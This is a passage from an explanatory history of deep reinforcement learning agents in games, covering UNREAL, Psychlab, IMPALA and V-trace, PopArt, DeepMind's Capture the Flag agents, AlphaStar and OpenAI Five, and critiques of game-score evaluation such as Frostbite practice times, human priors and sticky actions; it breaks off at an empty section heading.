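An agent that learns only from reward learns little while rewards are absent, even though its network is processing thousands of images. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) presented UNREAL, an agent that also learns from this unrewarded experience. UNREAL is A3C with three extra training tasks, none of which needs additional information from the game.

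The main auxiliary task was pixel control. The researchers divided most of the image into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and the network learned which actions would change each cell's pixels the most. Large changes on the screen often accompany important events. In the second task, reward prediction, the network received three successive frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples came from moments just before a reward, however rare those moments were in play. The last task repeated the critic's training on the agent's most recent 2,000 steps.

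UNREAL's extra tasks help indirectly by training the same image-processing layers that the agent uses to choose its actions. The agent never acts on what it learns about changing pixels.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 Labyrinth levels, of the same four kinds that Beattie and colleagues released with DeepMind Lab the following month. UNREAL's mean human-normalised score was 87%, compared with 54% for A3C, and its median was 92%, compared with 45%. The paper says the mean more than doubled, but only the median did. UNREAL matched A3C's best performance with about a tenth of the experience. It scored 116% on one laser tag level and learned a fruit-gathering level on which A3C had made no progress.

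The agent's scores depended on what its network had to learn about the images. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues also tried training A3C to reconstruct its input image, a common technique at the time. This sped up learning at first but lowered the final scores. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. They suspected that reconstruction makes the network learn too much about irrelevant scenery, since rewarding objects are rarely in view.

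The 87% comes from separate agents, each trained and scored on its own level. It averages the three best runs from a search through many training settings, so a typical run would have scored lower.

### Psychlab

A score of 116% at laser tag gives little information about how an agent sees its opponents, because most game levels require several abilities at once and there may be more than one way to do well. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) therefore built Psychlab, a psychology laboratory inside DeepMind Lab, and used it to examine UNREAL.

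In Psychlab, the agent stands in front of a large simulated monitor and answers by turning to look at a target. It earns one point for each correct trial. The trials get harder when the agent answers at least 75% correctly at the next difficulty level, and easier when it falls below 50% at its current level. The result is a threshold, such as the smallest symbol the agent can read, which is easier to interpret than a total score. The comparison with humans was weak because the only person tested was one of the paper's authors.

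One test used the Landolt C, a ring with a gap that opticians use to measure eyesight. The viewer has to report the direction of the gap as the ring shrinks. UNREAL did worse than the human observer, both when the human saw a sharper image and when both saw the same 84 by 84 pixels. The second result showed that the image contained the necessary detail but the agent failed to use it. Leibo and colleagues suggested that the network might lose this detail in its early layers, which sample the image coarsely.

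They then gave UNREAL a simple pointing task, in which it had to look at a letter E. It learned much faster when the letter was large. In another version, the object on the left was worth 2 points and the one on the right 1. UNREAL usually learned to choose the left object when the two were the same size, but tended to settle on the right one when it was bigger.

The probable cause is the design of the network. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the image and adds up the learning signals from all of them, so a large object, which covers more positions, produces a larger update. If this explanation is right, any agent of similar design will learn about large objects before small ones and may get stuck on a second-best strategy. In an ordinary game, the only sign would be a somewhat lower score.

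Leibo and colleagues also used the finding to design a remedy. They rendered the game at 168 by 168 pixels, then kept most of the pixels near the centre and fewer towards the edges, which brought the image back to 84 by 84. This roughly imitates the human fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision, and enlarges whatever the agent is facing in the network's input. They expected the change to help in laser tag, where the important object is usually at the centre of the view, and it improved UNREAL's scores on all eight laser tag levels. This is good evidence for the diagnosis because they had not built those levels to test it.

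UNREAL performed at chance on three tests that require combining information over time: judging which way most of the dots in a cloud were moving, noticing whether an array of objects had changed after a delay, and tracking several identical moving circles. Its LSTM could in principle combine information this way, but training had not taught it to. Researchers teach monkeys the moving-dots test in stages, starting with simply looking at a point, and Leibo and colleagues thought agents might need similar preparation.

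### DMLab-30 and IMPALA

In February 2018, DeepMind (2018) announced DMLab-30, a set of thirty DeepMind Lab levels for training a single agent on many tasks. The levels include mazes, outdoor landscapes, laser tag, object puzzles, written instructions in conversational English, and four tests from Psychlab. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained the accompanying agent, IMPALA, on all thirty levels with one network. The agent's input did not identify the level, so it had to infer the task from what it saw and the rewards it received.

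Training on thirty levels takes an enormous amount of experience, and A3C was too slow to provide it. In A3C, each copy of the agent plays and also computes its own corrections to the shared network. IMPALA separates these jobs:

1. Each actor, a program that only plays, fetches the latest policy from the learner.
2. The actor plays 100 steps of its level and sends the observations, actions and rewards to a queue.
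3. The learner, running on a graphics processor, takes batches from the queue and updates the network, without waiting for any particular actor.

With 500 processor cores and one graphics processor, this arrangement handled 250,000 frames a second, over thirty times as many as A3C on a single machine.

The drawback is that the experience is slightly out of date. While an actor plays its 100 steps, the learner may update the policy several times. The learner then has to judge its current policy from the actions of an older one. Espeholt and colleagues corrected for this with a method called V-trace, which computes a new target for the critic's estimate at step s:

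target = V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) × (c_s × … × c_(t−1)) × ρ_t × [r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t)], summed over the n steps from t = s

The expression in square brackets is the surprise at step t, which is the reward r_t plus the discounted value of the next view, minus the value of the current one. The target is the old estimate plus a weighted sum of later surprises. The weights c and ρ both come from the probability of the action under the learner's current policy divided by its probability under the actor's older policy. In the experiments, both were capped at 1. The weight ρ_t applies to the surprise at step t, while the product of the c's reduces the influence of surprises that followed an action the current policy would seldom take.

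For example, suppose the critic's values for three successive views are 4, 5 and 5, the rewards are 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99. Both surprises are then 0.95. If the two policies agree, all the weights are 1 and the target is 4 + 0.95 + 0.94, or 5.89. If the actor instead took its first action with probability 0.5, but the current policy gives that action a probability of 0.1, the ratio is 0.2. It shrinks both terms, because the second surprise also depended on the first action, and the target falls to 4 + 0.19 + 0.19, or 4.38.

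Without the caps, several ratios above 1 could multiply into a huge and erratic correction. The caps add some bias, because capping ρ makes the critic learn the value of a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one. Even so, on a level about finding goals in a maze, IMPALA scored 229 with V-trace and 95 with no correction. When half of each training batch came from a store of older experience, the scores were 251 and 85.

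### The capped score and the evidence for transfer

Espeholt and colleagues combined the thirty results into a capped mean. They calculated the human-normalised score for each level, counted anything above 100% as 100%, and averaged the scores. An agent that scores 300% on one level and 20% on another has an uncapped mean of 160%, which looks superhuman even though the agent does very poorly on the second level. Its capped mean is 60%, and it can raise that only by improving on the second level.

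A capped mean still doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Two levels at 60% each would give the same figure.

A single IMPALA agent trained on all thirty levels of DMLab-30 had a capped mean of 49.4%, compared with 23.8% for A3C. Thirty separate IMPALA agents, each trained on one level, averaged 44.5%. Espeholt and colleagues concluded that the single agent had benefited from transfer, with practice on some levels improving its play on others. In earlier Atari experiments, learning one game had often interfered with learning another.

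Part of the gap between those two averages came from population-based training, a method that adjusts the training settings during the run. The 49.4% agent used it and the separate agents did not. Without it, the single agent scored 46.5%, only two points more than the separate agents. The separate agents also had to use the same training settings on all thirty levels, which may have lowered some of their scores.

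The results for individual levels are more informative. The agent that scored 49.4% beat the specialists on 19 levels, lost to them on eight and tied on three. The capped averages below are calculated from the raw scores that Espeholt and colleagues published for each level.

| Kind of level | Number of levels | Thirty separate agents | One agent for all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following or answering in language | 4 | 58% | 82% |
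| Exploring mazes for goals and objects | 8 | 56% | 72% |
| Mazes with irreversible paths | 2 | 25% | 38% |
| Laser tag | 4 | 15% | 19% |
| Objects and puzzles in rooms | 5 | 41% | 39% |
| Psychlab tests | 4 | 20% | 19% |
| Outdoor landscapes | 3 | 86% | 50% |

Transfer is easiest to see in the language levels. On the level that set a randomly chosen task, the specialist did worse than random play, while the single agent reached 28% of the human score, probably helped by words and objects it had learned on the other language levels. Something similar seems to have happened in laser tag. On three of the four levels, the specialists scored almost nothing, perhaps because beginners rarely tag anyone, while the single agent reached between 4% and 23% of the human score.

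On the outdoor levels, the specialists outscored the single agent. On one with a large fixed map, the specialist scored 94% and the single agent 29%. A specialist can use its whole network for one landscape, while the single agent had to use the same network for 29 other levels too. The evidence therefore supports transfer between related tasks but also shows worse performance on some others, and the average score hides both effects.

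### PopArt

Part of that disadvantage came from the size of the rewards. Larger rewards cause larger corrections in a shared network, so a level where a good player scores hundreds of points can dominate the training, while one where a good player scores twelve may have little effect. DQN counted every gain as +1, but this only partly solves the problem, since some levels give rewards far more often than others. The totals also grow as the agent improves, so nobody can set the right scale in advance.

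Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, adjusted the scale automatically. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns on each level and measures each return by how many standard deviations it is from the mean. Suppose returns average 200 on a maze level, with a standard deviation of 50, and 4 on a laser tag level, with a standard deviation of 1. A maze run worth 250 and a laser tag run worth 5 are both one standard deviation above average, so they have the same influence on the policy. Without the rescaling, the maze run would have had fifty times the influence.

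Changing the units could disrupt what the critic has already learned. If the network's output for some view is 0.5 in the old units, it stands for 200 + 0.5 × 50, or 225 points. When the mean moves to 210 and the standard deviation to 60, the same output would stand for 240. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same time so that the output becomes 0.25, which still stands for 225. Only the critic uses the level's identity, and only during training, so the policy has to work without it.

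PopArt raised IMPALA's capped mean on DMLab-30 from 58.4% to 72.8%. The 58.4% baseline is higher than the earlier 49.4% mainly because Hessel and colleagues gave the agent more actions after finding that it could not solve some levels with the original set. The original agent could turn only in steps of one size and could not look up or down. They added finer and coarser turns, which helped with aiming in laser tag, and vertical movements of the view, which a few Psychlab levels require.

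This changes how some of the original results should be read. The first IMPALA agent, for example, scored zero on the Psychlab test of visual search, a task that UNREAL could learn almost perfectly. IMPALA most likely failed because it could not point its view at the answer, in which case the score does not measure its ability to search.

PopArt helped even more on Atari. It raised the median score of a single IMPALA network trained on all 57 games from 60% to 111%. When the network was trained on the games' original points instead of rewards limited to between −1 and +1, the median was 107% with PopArt and practically zero without it. With PopArt, this single network played about half the games at or above the level of the human reference player, whereas DQN had needed a new network for every game.

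The agents still learned slowly. Hessel and colleagues trained agents on DMLab-30 for ten billion frames, equivalent to more than five years of continuous play at the game's normal speed, or about two months for each level. Adding UNREAL's pixel control let agents reach the same score in around two billion frames.

### What the thirty levels tested

DMLab-30 tested whether one network could hold many skills at once, and by late 2018 one network largely could. But the skills had much in common, because every level used the same body, controls and first-person view, and objects moved in the same way. An agent that had learned to walk through a doorway in one level could do so in the others. The Atari games share little besides the joystick, so the Atari result is better evidence of breadth in this respect.

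DMLab-30 was a much weaker test of whether an agent could cope with something new. Only two of the thirty levels, one about collecting good objects and one about exploiting delayed effects, had separate held-out versions for testing, and the option that turns on held-out levels is off by default in DeepMind's documentation for the platform. On the other 28, agents were tested on further episodes of levels they had already trained on. Some of these levels have maps that vary, so an agent might face an unfamiliar layout, but the task was always one it had trained on.

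Training on the other 29 levels did not help the original IMPALA agent on either held-out version. It scored 58% against the specialists' 90% on the first and 3% against their 9% on the second.

Only two of the 30 levels in the average are such levels, so even a serious failure on them barely lowers it. Hessel and colleagues reported that their improved IMPALA scored 60.6% on the training levels and 58.4% on the test set, a gap of 2.2 points. If the other 28 levels contributed equally to both figures, the agent lost about 33 points on each of the two levels. With PopArt the gap was 0.7 points, which under the same assumption means a loss of roughly 10 points on each.

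## Quake III Capture the Flag, 2018 to 2019

DeepMind's next large experiment on the same platform used a single game, but more of each match was unfamiliar to the agents than in DMLab-30. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in teams, then tested them on new maps, with and against unfamiliar human players. *Science* published a later version in May 2019.

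### One result per match

In Capture the Flag, each team has a flag at its base. A player scores a capture by touching the other team's flag, carrying it home and touching their own flag, which must be at its base. Players can tag opponents with a laser-like gadget. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and restarts at their own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

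The indoor maps were mazes of rooms and corridors. A program generated a new one for every match and rotated it at random so that agents could not navigate by the sky. The researchers generated 1,000 outdoor maps in advance, with hills, boulders and cacti, and held out ten for testing.

Fifteen times a second, an agent received a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and picked one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. It made 4,500 choices in a match and then received a single result. Credit assignment was therefore much harder than in Go, and a winning agent's teammate may have done all the work. Discounting added to the difficulty, because with the agents' discount factor of 0.99, a win counted for about a fifth of its value ten seconds before the end of the match and about a ten-thousandth a minute before.

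Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent on the match result alone, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent never got much better than random play.

### The FTW agent

Quake III Arena awards points during a match, such as six for capturing a flag and one for picking it up. These points come often enough to learn from, but an agent that maximises them may not win the most matches. The new agent, FTW ("For The Win"), therefore had its own internal reward for each of 13 events, including "I picked up the flag", "my teammate captured the flag" and "I was tagged with the flag". Each agent started with random sizes for these rewards, and a second, slower training process adjusted them towards values that produced more wins.

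*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's article on the *Science* version, says the agents learned everything from "a single reinforcement signal per match", but this describes only the slower process. The reinforcement learning used the 13 events, and the researchers had decided in advance which were good and which were bad. Later adjustments changed the size of a reward but could not turn a penalty into a reward.

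The agent's memory also worked at two speeds. A fast LSTM updated at every step, and a slow one updated once every 5 to 19 steps, or roughly every third of a second to every 1.3 seconds. At each update, the slow network forecast the fast network's internal state until the next update. Training then maximised

expected reward − D(fast, slow)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the fast network's probabilities depart from the forecast. The training process also adjusted the weight of this penalty. If an opponent suddenly appears, the fast network can depart from the forecast because the gain in reward is worth the penalty. Otherwise it does better to stay close, which encourages sequences of actions that fit together. Both networks could write to and read from an external memory, and the agent also trained on UNREAL's auxiliary tasks.

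### Population-based training

The slower process was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Researchers normally choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the network, before training starts, and they have to start again if they choose poorly. Population-based training runs many networks at once with different settings. From time to time, a network that is doing badly copies a better one (the "exploit" step), makes small random changes to the copied settings (the "explore" step) and continues training.

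Because the settings change during the run, the method can find a sequence of settings that works better than any single one. In a toy example from the 2017 paper, the aim is to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9. One setting lets training shrink only x, and the other only y. A run that keeps the same setting throughout cannot get above 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, but one that switches partway can shrink both and approach the maximum of 1.2.

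For Capture the Flag, DeepMind trained 30 agents together. They played with and against one another, which gave each agent more varied teammates and opponents than copies of itself would have. The matchmaking favoured players of similar strength, because agents learn little from a match with a predictable result.

An Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, tracked each agent's strength. Suppose agent A has a rating of 1,300 and agent B a rating of 1,200. A team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings, so two copies of A are 200 points ahead of two copies of B. Their chance of winning is

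1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76

The threshold for copying was 70%, so B replaces its network, internal rewards and training settings with A's. Each copied value then has a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. If A's reward for tagging an opponent is 0.5 and that value changes, B might continue with 0.6. The slow network's update interval gets a new random value, perhaps 12 steps instead of A's 8. B then plays at least 1,000 games before its settings can change again. If the higher reward for tagging helps it win, B's rating rises and other agents start to copy B. If not, B will probably copy another agent.

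Most copies change very little. If each value is drawn separately, about half of all copies leave all 13 internal rewards as they were.

Population based training favours whatever works best at the moment, which Jaderberg and colleagues listed among its limitations. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the learning rate as an example. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run and lower it late, and they can produce better final networks than population based training does.

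### The tournament with people

Each agent trained on about 450,000 games, which would take more than four years of non-stop play at normal speed. According to DeepMind's article, the agents passed the average human player in the study after about 100,000 games and the strong players after about 180,000. They finished with a rating of nearly 1,600, compared with around 500 for random play.

The human ratings came from 40 people with experience of first-person games. They played in five groups of eight, on newly generated indoor maps. After two practice matches against Quake's scripted bots, each person played seven matches with randomly assigned teammates and opponents, who could be people or agents. The players did not know which were agents, and the rules did not allow them to communicate.

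Two FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than two people. No pair of people beat a pair of agents, but a person paired with an agent did so about 5% of the time. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than their human teammates.

These results are strong evidence that the agents were better than this group under these conditions. But the "strong" humans were the best eight of the 40 participants, ranked by their results in the same tournament, not professional players. Each participant also played this version of the game for only about 45 minutes, including practice.

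### Which parts of the agent mattered

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained simpler versions of the agent. One learned from Quake's standard points by playing against copies of itself, and its rating levelled off below that of the strong humans. They also had pairs of agents play "fetch", which is Capture the Flag without opponents, to compare navigation and cooperation separately from fighting.

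| Agent | Flags per match of fetch |
|---|---|
| Playing copies of itself, with Quake's points | 9 |
| Population-based training, with Quake's points | 14 |
| Population-based training, with learned internal rewards | 23 |
| Full FTW agent, with two-speed memory | 37 |
| Full FTW agent trained on fetch itself | 44 |

Every addition helped, and the two-speed memory helped most. Quake's scripted bots, which had access to the full map and game state, managed 14. The full agent had never trained on fetch, yet it collected 84% as many flags as an agent trained only on fetch. Its training therefore transferred, though to an easier version of the same game.

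### Reaction time and aim

Fast reflexes could have explained much of the agents' success. The agents took an average of 258 milliseconds to try to tag a newly visible opponent, while people took 559. The agents' attempts succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people. But people had the advantage of sharper images and finer control, and they made 17% of their successful tags at long range, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

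To test the effect of aim, the researchers randomly cancelled some of the agents' tags. Against mid-level bots, the agents won nearly every match with their normal accuracy. When their accuracy was reduced to 40%, below the human level, they still won 90% of matches. They won more often than people did even then, but their average margin in flags was about the same.

The first test of reaction time was less convincing because it could not slow the agents to the human average of 627 milliseconds for a successful tag. Cancelling some of the agents' tags also delayed their successful ones. Delays of up to 375 milliseconds made no difference, but at 448 milliseconds the win rate against bots fell to 85%.

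For the 2019 version, DeepMind trained new agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, so they acted on an image four steps old. Strong human players won 21% of their matches against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but picked up, captured and recovered flags more often. These results are much better evidence that agents had learned good strategy than results without the delay, because the delay removed most of the advantage in tagging and still left a large gap in results.

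### The games testers

People had little time to study the agents during the tournament, so DeepMind asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. The testers could talk to each other, and they played against two agents that no longer learned between matches. After six hours on one complex level that the agents had not trained on, the testers were winning consistently. They drew maps of the level, worked out which routes the agents took most often, and coordinated their own runs to avoid those routes.

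The testers could not find a reliable strategy when each match had a new map. Even after a total of twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of their matches and drew 6%. They won 30% against the agents with delayed reactions.

IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind gets software agents to work together* (2019) pointed out that the testers' success on the fixed map was in a supplementary document and not in the main *Science* paper. The result deserved more prominence, because the changing maps that forced the agents to learn general strategies also hid the agents' habits from opponents. On the fixed map, the two testers needed only an afternoon to find habits that 450,000 games had not removed.

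### What the agents' networks represented

The researchers also examined the information in the agents' internal states. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about a match, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five moments in the past, present and future. For each of the 200 questions, they trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from the activity of the agent's two LSTMs.

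The classifier for whether both flags were lying outside their bases scored 91%, where guessing gives 50%. For the agent trained on Quake's points by playing itself, the score was 70%. Some facts had their own neuron, such as one that was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 games, this information was spread across many neurons, but by about 200,000 a single neuron was enough to read it. Nobody had trained the agents to represent these facts. A classifier can show that the information is there, but not that the agent uses it to choose actions.

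Each agent had an external memory. Once it had found the entrances to both bases, it mostly recalled memories it had stored at those entrances, which would help it plan a route on a map it had just learned.

To study how the agents played, Jaderberg and colleagues cut matches into two-second pieces and had a program sort them into 32 groups of similar play. Several groups matched familiar human tactics. Agents waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, defended their own base, or followed a teammate carrying the flag. Of the agents compared, only those with the two-speed memory waited in the opponents' base.

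The agents often followed a teammate midway through training, but later mostly stopped. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's AI has used teamwork to beat humans at a first-person shooter* (2019) listed this among the strategies that helped the agents win, but the best agents had largely abandoned it. The agents defended their base more often late in training, as their internal penalty for an opponent's capture doubled. They played most like humans after 200,000 games, around the time their ratings passed those of the strong human players, and became less like them as they improved further.

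### How unfamiliar the test was

In the human tournament, the map layout and the human teammates and opponents were new to the agents. In other tests, the agents did well on larger maps than they had trained on and in teams of one to four, although they had trained only in pairs. NDTV quoted Czarnecki as saying that random maps meant the solutions "have to be general".

The same program made the training maps and the test maps. On every indoor map, the red team's base was red, the blue team's was blue, empty rooms were grey and corridors were yellow. An agent could recognise a base by its colour, even in a maze it had never seen. The rules, the controls and the tagging gadget also stayed the same. The tournament tested whether agents could apply a well-practised skill on new maps and with new players, not whether they could learn a new game.

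In 2019, DeepMind said it had extended the methods to the full version of Quake III Arena, which has more game types, more equipment and maps that professionals use. It said initial results showed the agents starting to challenge its own researchers.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a high level in the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five did the same in Dota 2, in which teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Both games are more complex than Capture the Flag, but neither agent had to work from the pixels on the screen.

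| | FTW | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game** | Capture the Flag on generated maps | Full StarCraft II | Dota 2 with 17 of 117 heroes and some items removed |
| **Observations** | Small colour image | Overview map and list of units | About 16,000 values from the game |
| **Human input to training** | A list of good and bad events | Recorded human games | Hand-designed rewards and scripts for some decisions |
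| **Best result against people** | Beat 40 experienced players | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| **Exploitability** | Two testers won consistently on one fixed map | Not measured under repeated play | 29 of 3,193 public teams won at least once |

The first version of AlphaStar beat two professionals in private. According to Canaan, Salge and colleagues in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), it could see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from its own units. DeepMind then made it move a camera around the map as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. DeepMind announced in *AlphaStar* (2019) that by October 2019 a new version had reached the top league without any restrictions on the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes limits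 on its rate of actions, the kind Vinyals had wanted from the start. Unlike FTW, AlphaStar began by copying people, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players.

AlphaStar's training also addressed more directly the weakness that the games testers had found in FTW. Alongside the main agents, DeepMind trained "exploiters" solely to find strategies that beat them, and the main agents then had to learn to defend against those strategies. This probably made AlphaStar harder to exploit, but its public matches did not test that, because it played under an anonymous account and opponents had no chance to study it.

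OpenAI Five did face opponents who were looking for weaknesses. After it beat the champions, OG, in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, but without them it still won 99.0%. The 42 losses weren't evenly spread. Canaan and colleagues note that one team won ten games in a row, which suggests a weakness that people could exploit repeatedly.

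The restriction to 17 heroes also made it much easier to pick heroes, which the teams take turns doing before a match. Irpan (2019) calculated that 17 heroes allow about 9.8 million line-ups, few enough for a program to estimate the chance of winning with every one. By the same calculation, all 117 heroes allow about 45 million billion, so the agent would have needed to learn how to pick them.

OpenAI Five also received the health and other details of all visible units at every step, while a person has to click on units one at a time. Critics cited by Canaan and colleagues called this close to cheating. Berner and colleagues acknowledged the difference but did not think it significantly biased the comparison. FTW received an image closer to what a person sees, and its delay experiment shows how researchers can settle such a dispute by removing the advantage, retraining the agent and measuring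 how well it still performs.

### How people read the result

In the 2018 paper, DeepMind said that the work brought it "closer to the goal of human-level intelligence". Its main argument was that population-based training with learned rewards assumes little about the structure of a game, so it should work in many other settings with several agents. AlphaStar supports this, since DeepMind says it was built partly on ideas from the Capture the Flag work.

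MIT Technology Review warned against reading too much into the success, arguing that the game was narrowly defined and that the same system probably couldn't transfer to another scenario. This objection is about the trained agent, and the experiments don't contradict it. Fetch was too similar to the original game to count as another scenario, and DeepMind did not report that an agent trained on Capture the Flag could play StarCraft II.

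Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, questioned whether the agents were really collaborating. In PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* (2019), Riedl pointed out that each agent responds on its own to what it observes, while people can talk to each other. The tournament did not allow people to talk either, so it left out much of what makes human teams effective. The testers did talk, and precise communication was part of the strategy that beat the agents. But the agents worked well with strangers who gave them no instructions, which is one useful form of cooperation.

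Greg Brockman of OpenAI defended games as a benchmark in the same article: "If you can't solve games, you can't expect to solve anything else." His argument implies that success in games is necessary for general intelligence, not that it is sufficient.

Canaan and colleagues went further and argued that no contest in a single game can show human-level intelligence. They listed seven ways a match between a person and a program can be unfair, including differences in what each side perceives, how much each has practised and what each already knows about the world. In their view, a completely fair match would need a machine that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. That standard is too strict to be useful for testing machines, but the list helps interpret the Capture the Flag result. DeepMind did a lot to even out reaction time and aim, but nothing comparable for practice. The agents had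 four years of practice and the participants had 45 minutes, although the participants also had years of experience with other games.

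## Early objections to reading intelligence from game scores, 2016 to 2020

Critics had objected since DQN that agents get far more practice than the people they are compared with. From 2016, critics increasingly backed this and other objections with experiments.

### Frostbite and the amount of practice

In the 1983 Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. The player has to enter the finished igloo before time runs out, while avoiding hazards such as bears and cold water.

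In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues used Frostbite to compare how people and DQN learn. The professional games tester in DeepMind's study had practised for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, and still reached less than 10% of the tester's score. Improved versions of DQN later reached 83% and 96%, but they also learned slowly. The one that reached 83% was below 3.5% after two hours, at 19% after 116 hours and at 46% after 231. Random play gives about 1.5%.

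Two of the paper's authors then tried the game themselves. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within 20 minutes they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, compared with the tester's average of 4,335. The trial was informal, both players were motivated, and DQN had no video to learn from. Still, a more careful trial would hardly close a gap of several hundred hours in practice time.

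Lake and colleagues thought the gap reflected a difference in what people and DQN learn. A person who understands Frostbite can immediately play for a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every floe exactly once, or beating a friend by only a little. DQN has learned which actions lead to points, so it needs more training to play for a new goal. Frostbite also helps DQN by giving points for each active floe. Without those points, DQN would have to complete an igloo by accident before it learned anything, while a person can guess the aim from the picture.

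One reviewer objected that people and DQN were not really doing the same task, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of solving related problems and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because a machine that learns like a person would also have to use what it already knows. Still, the 924 hours reflect both how efficiently DQN learns and how little it knew at the start, and the Frostbite comparison cannot separate the two.

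### What people know before they start

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of people's speed at video games comes from prior knowledge. They built a platform game in which the player, given no instructions, must fetch a key and take it to a door, using ladders and avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then redrew the game in several ways, hiding familiar cues but leaving the layout and rules unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version.

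| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| As with the confusing background, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
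| All of these object cues hidden | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. So many people gave up on the hardest version that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Some players said they could finish it only by memorising the game.

The redrawn games might have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also tested an agent that earned extra reward for exploring. The full game was too difficult for it, so they used a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the small game with its normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The agent needed about 4 million either way. Of the changes they tried, only making similar things look different slowed the agent down, nearly doubling the number of actions it needed. This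 is probably because the design of its convolutional network builds in the assumption that things that look alike are alike. So even an agent that learns "from scratch" has some prior knowledge in its design.

This experiment makes comparisons of practice times hard to interpret, because the tester's two hours don't include a lifetime of seeing ladders and keys. But familiarity with such objects doesn't explain the whole gap, since even with unfamiliar pictures, people finished the small game with about 600 times fewer actions than the agent. They still had other knowledge, such as how gravity works and what the arrow keys do. When the researchers turned the full game on its side or reversed the arrow keys, the average time rose to about three minutes. It is still unclear how much of the remaining advantage comes from knowledge and how much from better learning.

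Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found rewards hidden in the empty space.

Dubey and colleagues suggested that if people learn quickly because of earlier experience, agents could get such experience by training on many tasks, instead of having the knowledge built in. DeepMind's results on DMLab-30, published the same month, gave the idea some support, since the agent that trained on all thirty levels did much better on the language levels than the specialists did. But thirty levels of one 3D world provide far less experience than a person gets in childhood.

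### Memorised moves

A high score may also come from memorising a game. The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so in the Arcade Learning Environment each game started in the same state, and the same button presses always led to the same result. A program could therefore score highly by finding a good sequence of presses and repeating it without using any information from the screen.

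Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It records every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally presses a random button to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN on five games, with 50 million frames of play on each, and the Brute did better on two.

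They then added "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

The Brute's scores fell sharply, while DQN's barely changed. The objection to the test was therefore correct, because the test did not distinguish memorised moves from real play. DQN, however, was responding to what was on the screen.

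Researchers had already tried to prevent memorisation by starting each test after a random number of idle steps, or from a random point in a person's game. Machado and colleagues considered this insufficient, because everything after the starting point was still predictable and a program like the Brute could still do well. *Dopamine* (2018) describes software for reinforcement-learning research that uses sticky actions by default. Sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow, a successor to DQN, still outscored DQN.

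### Small changes to Breakout

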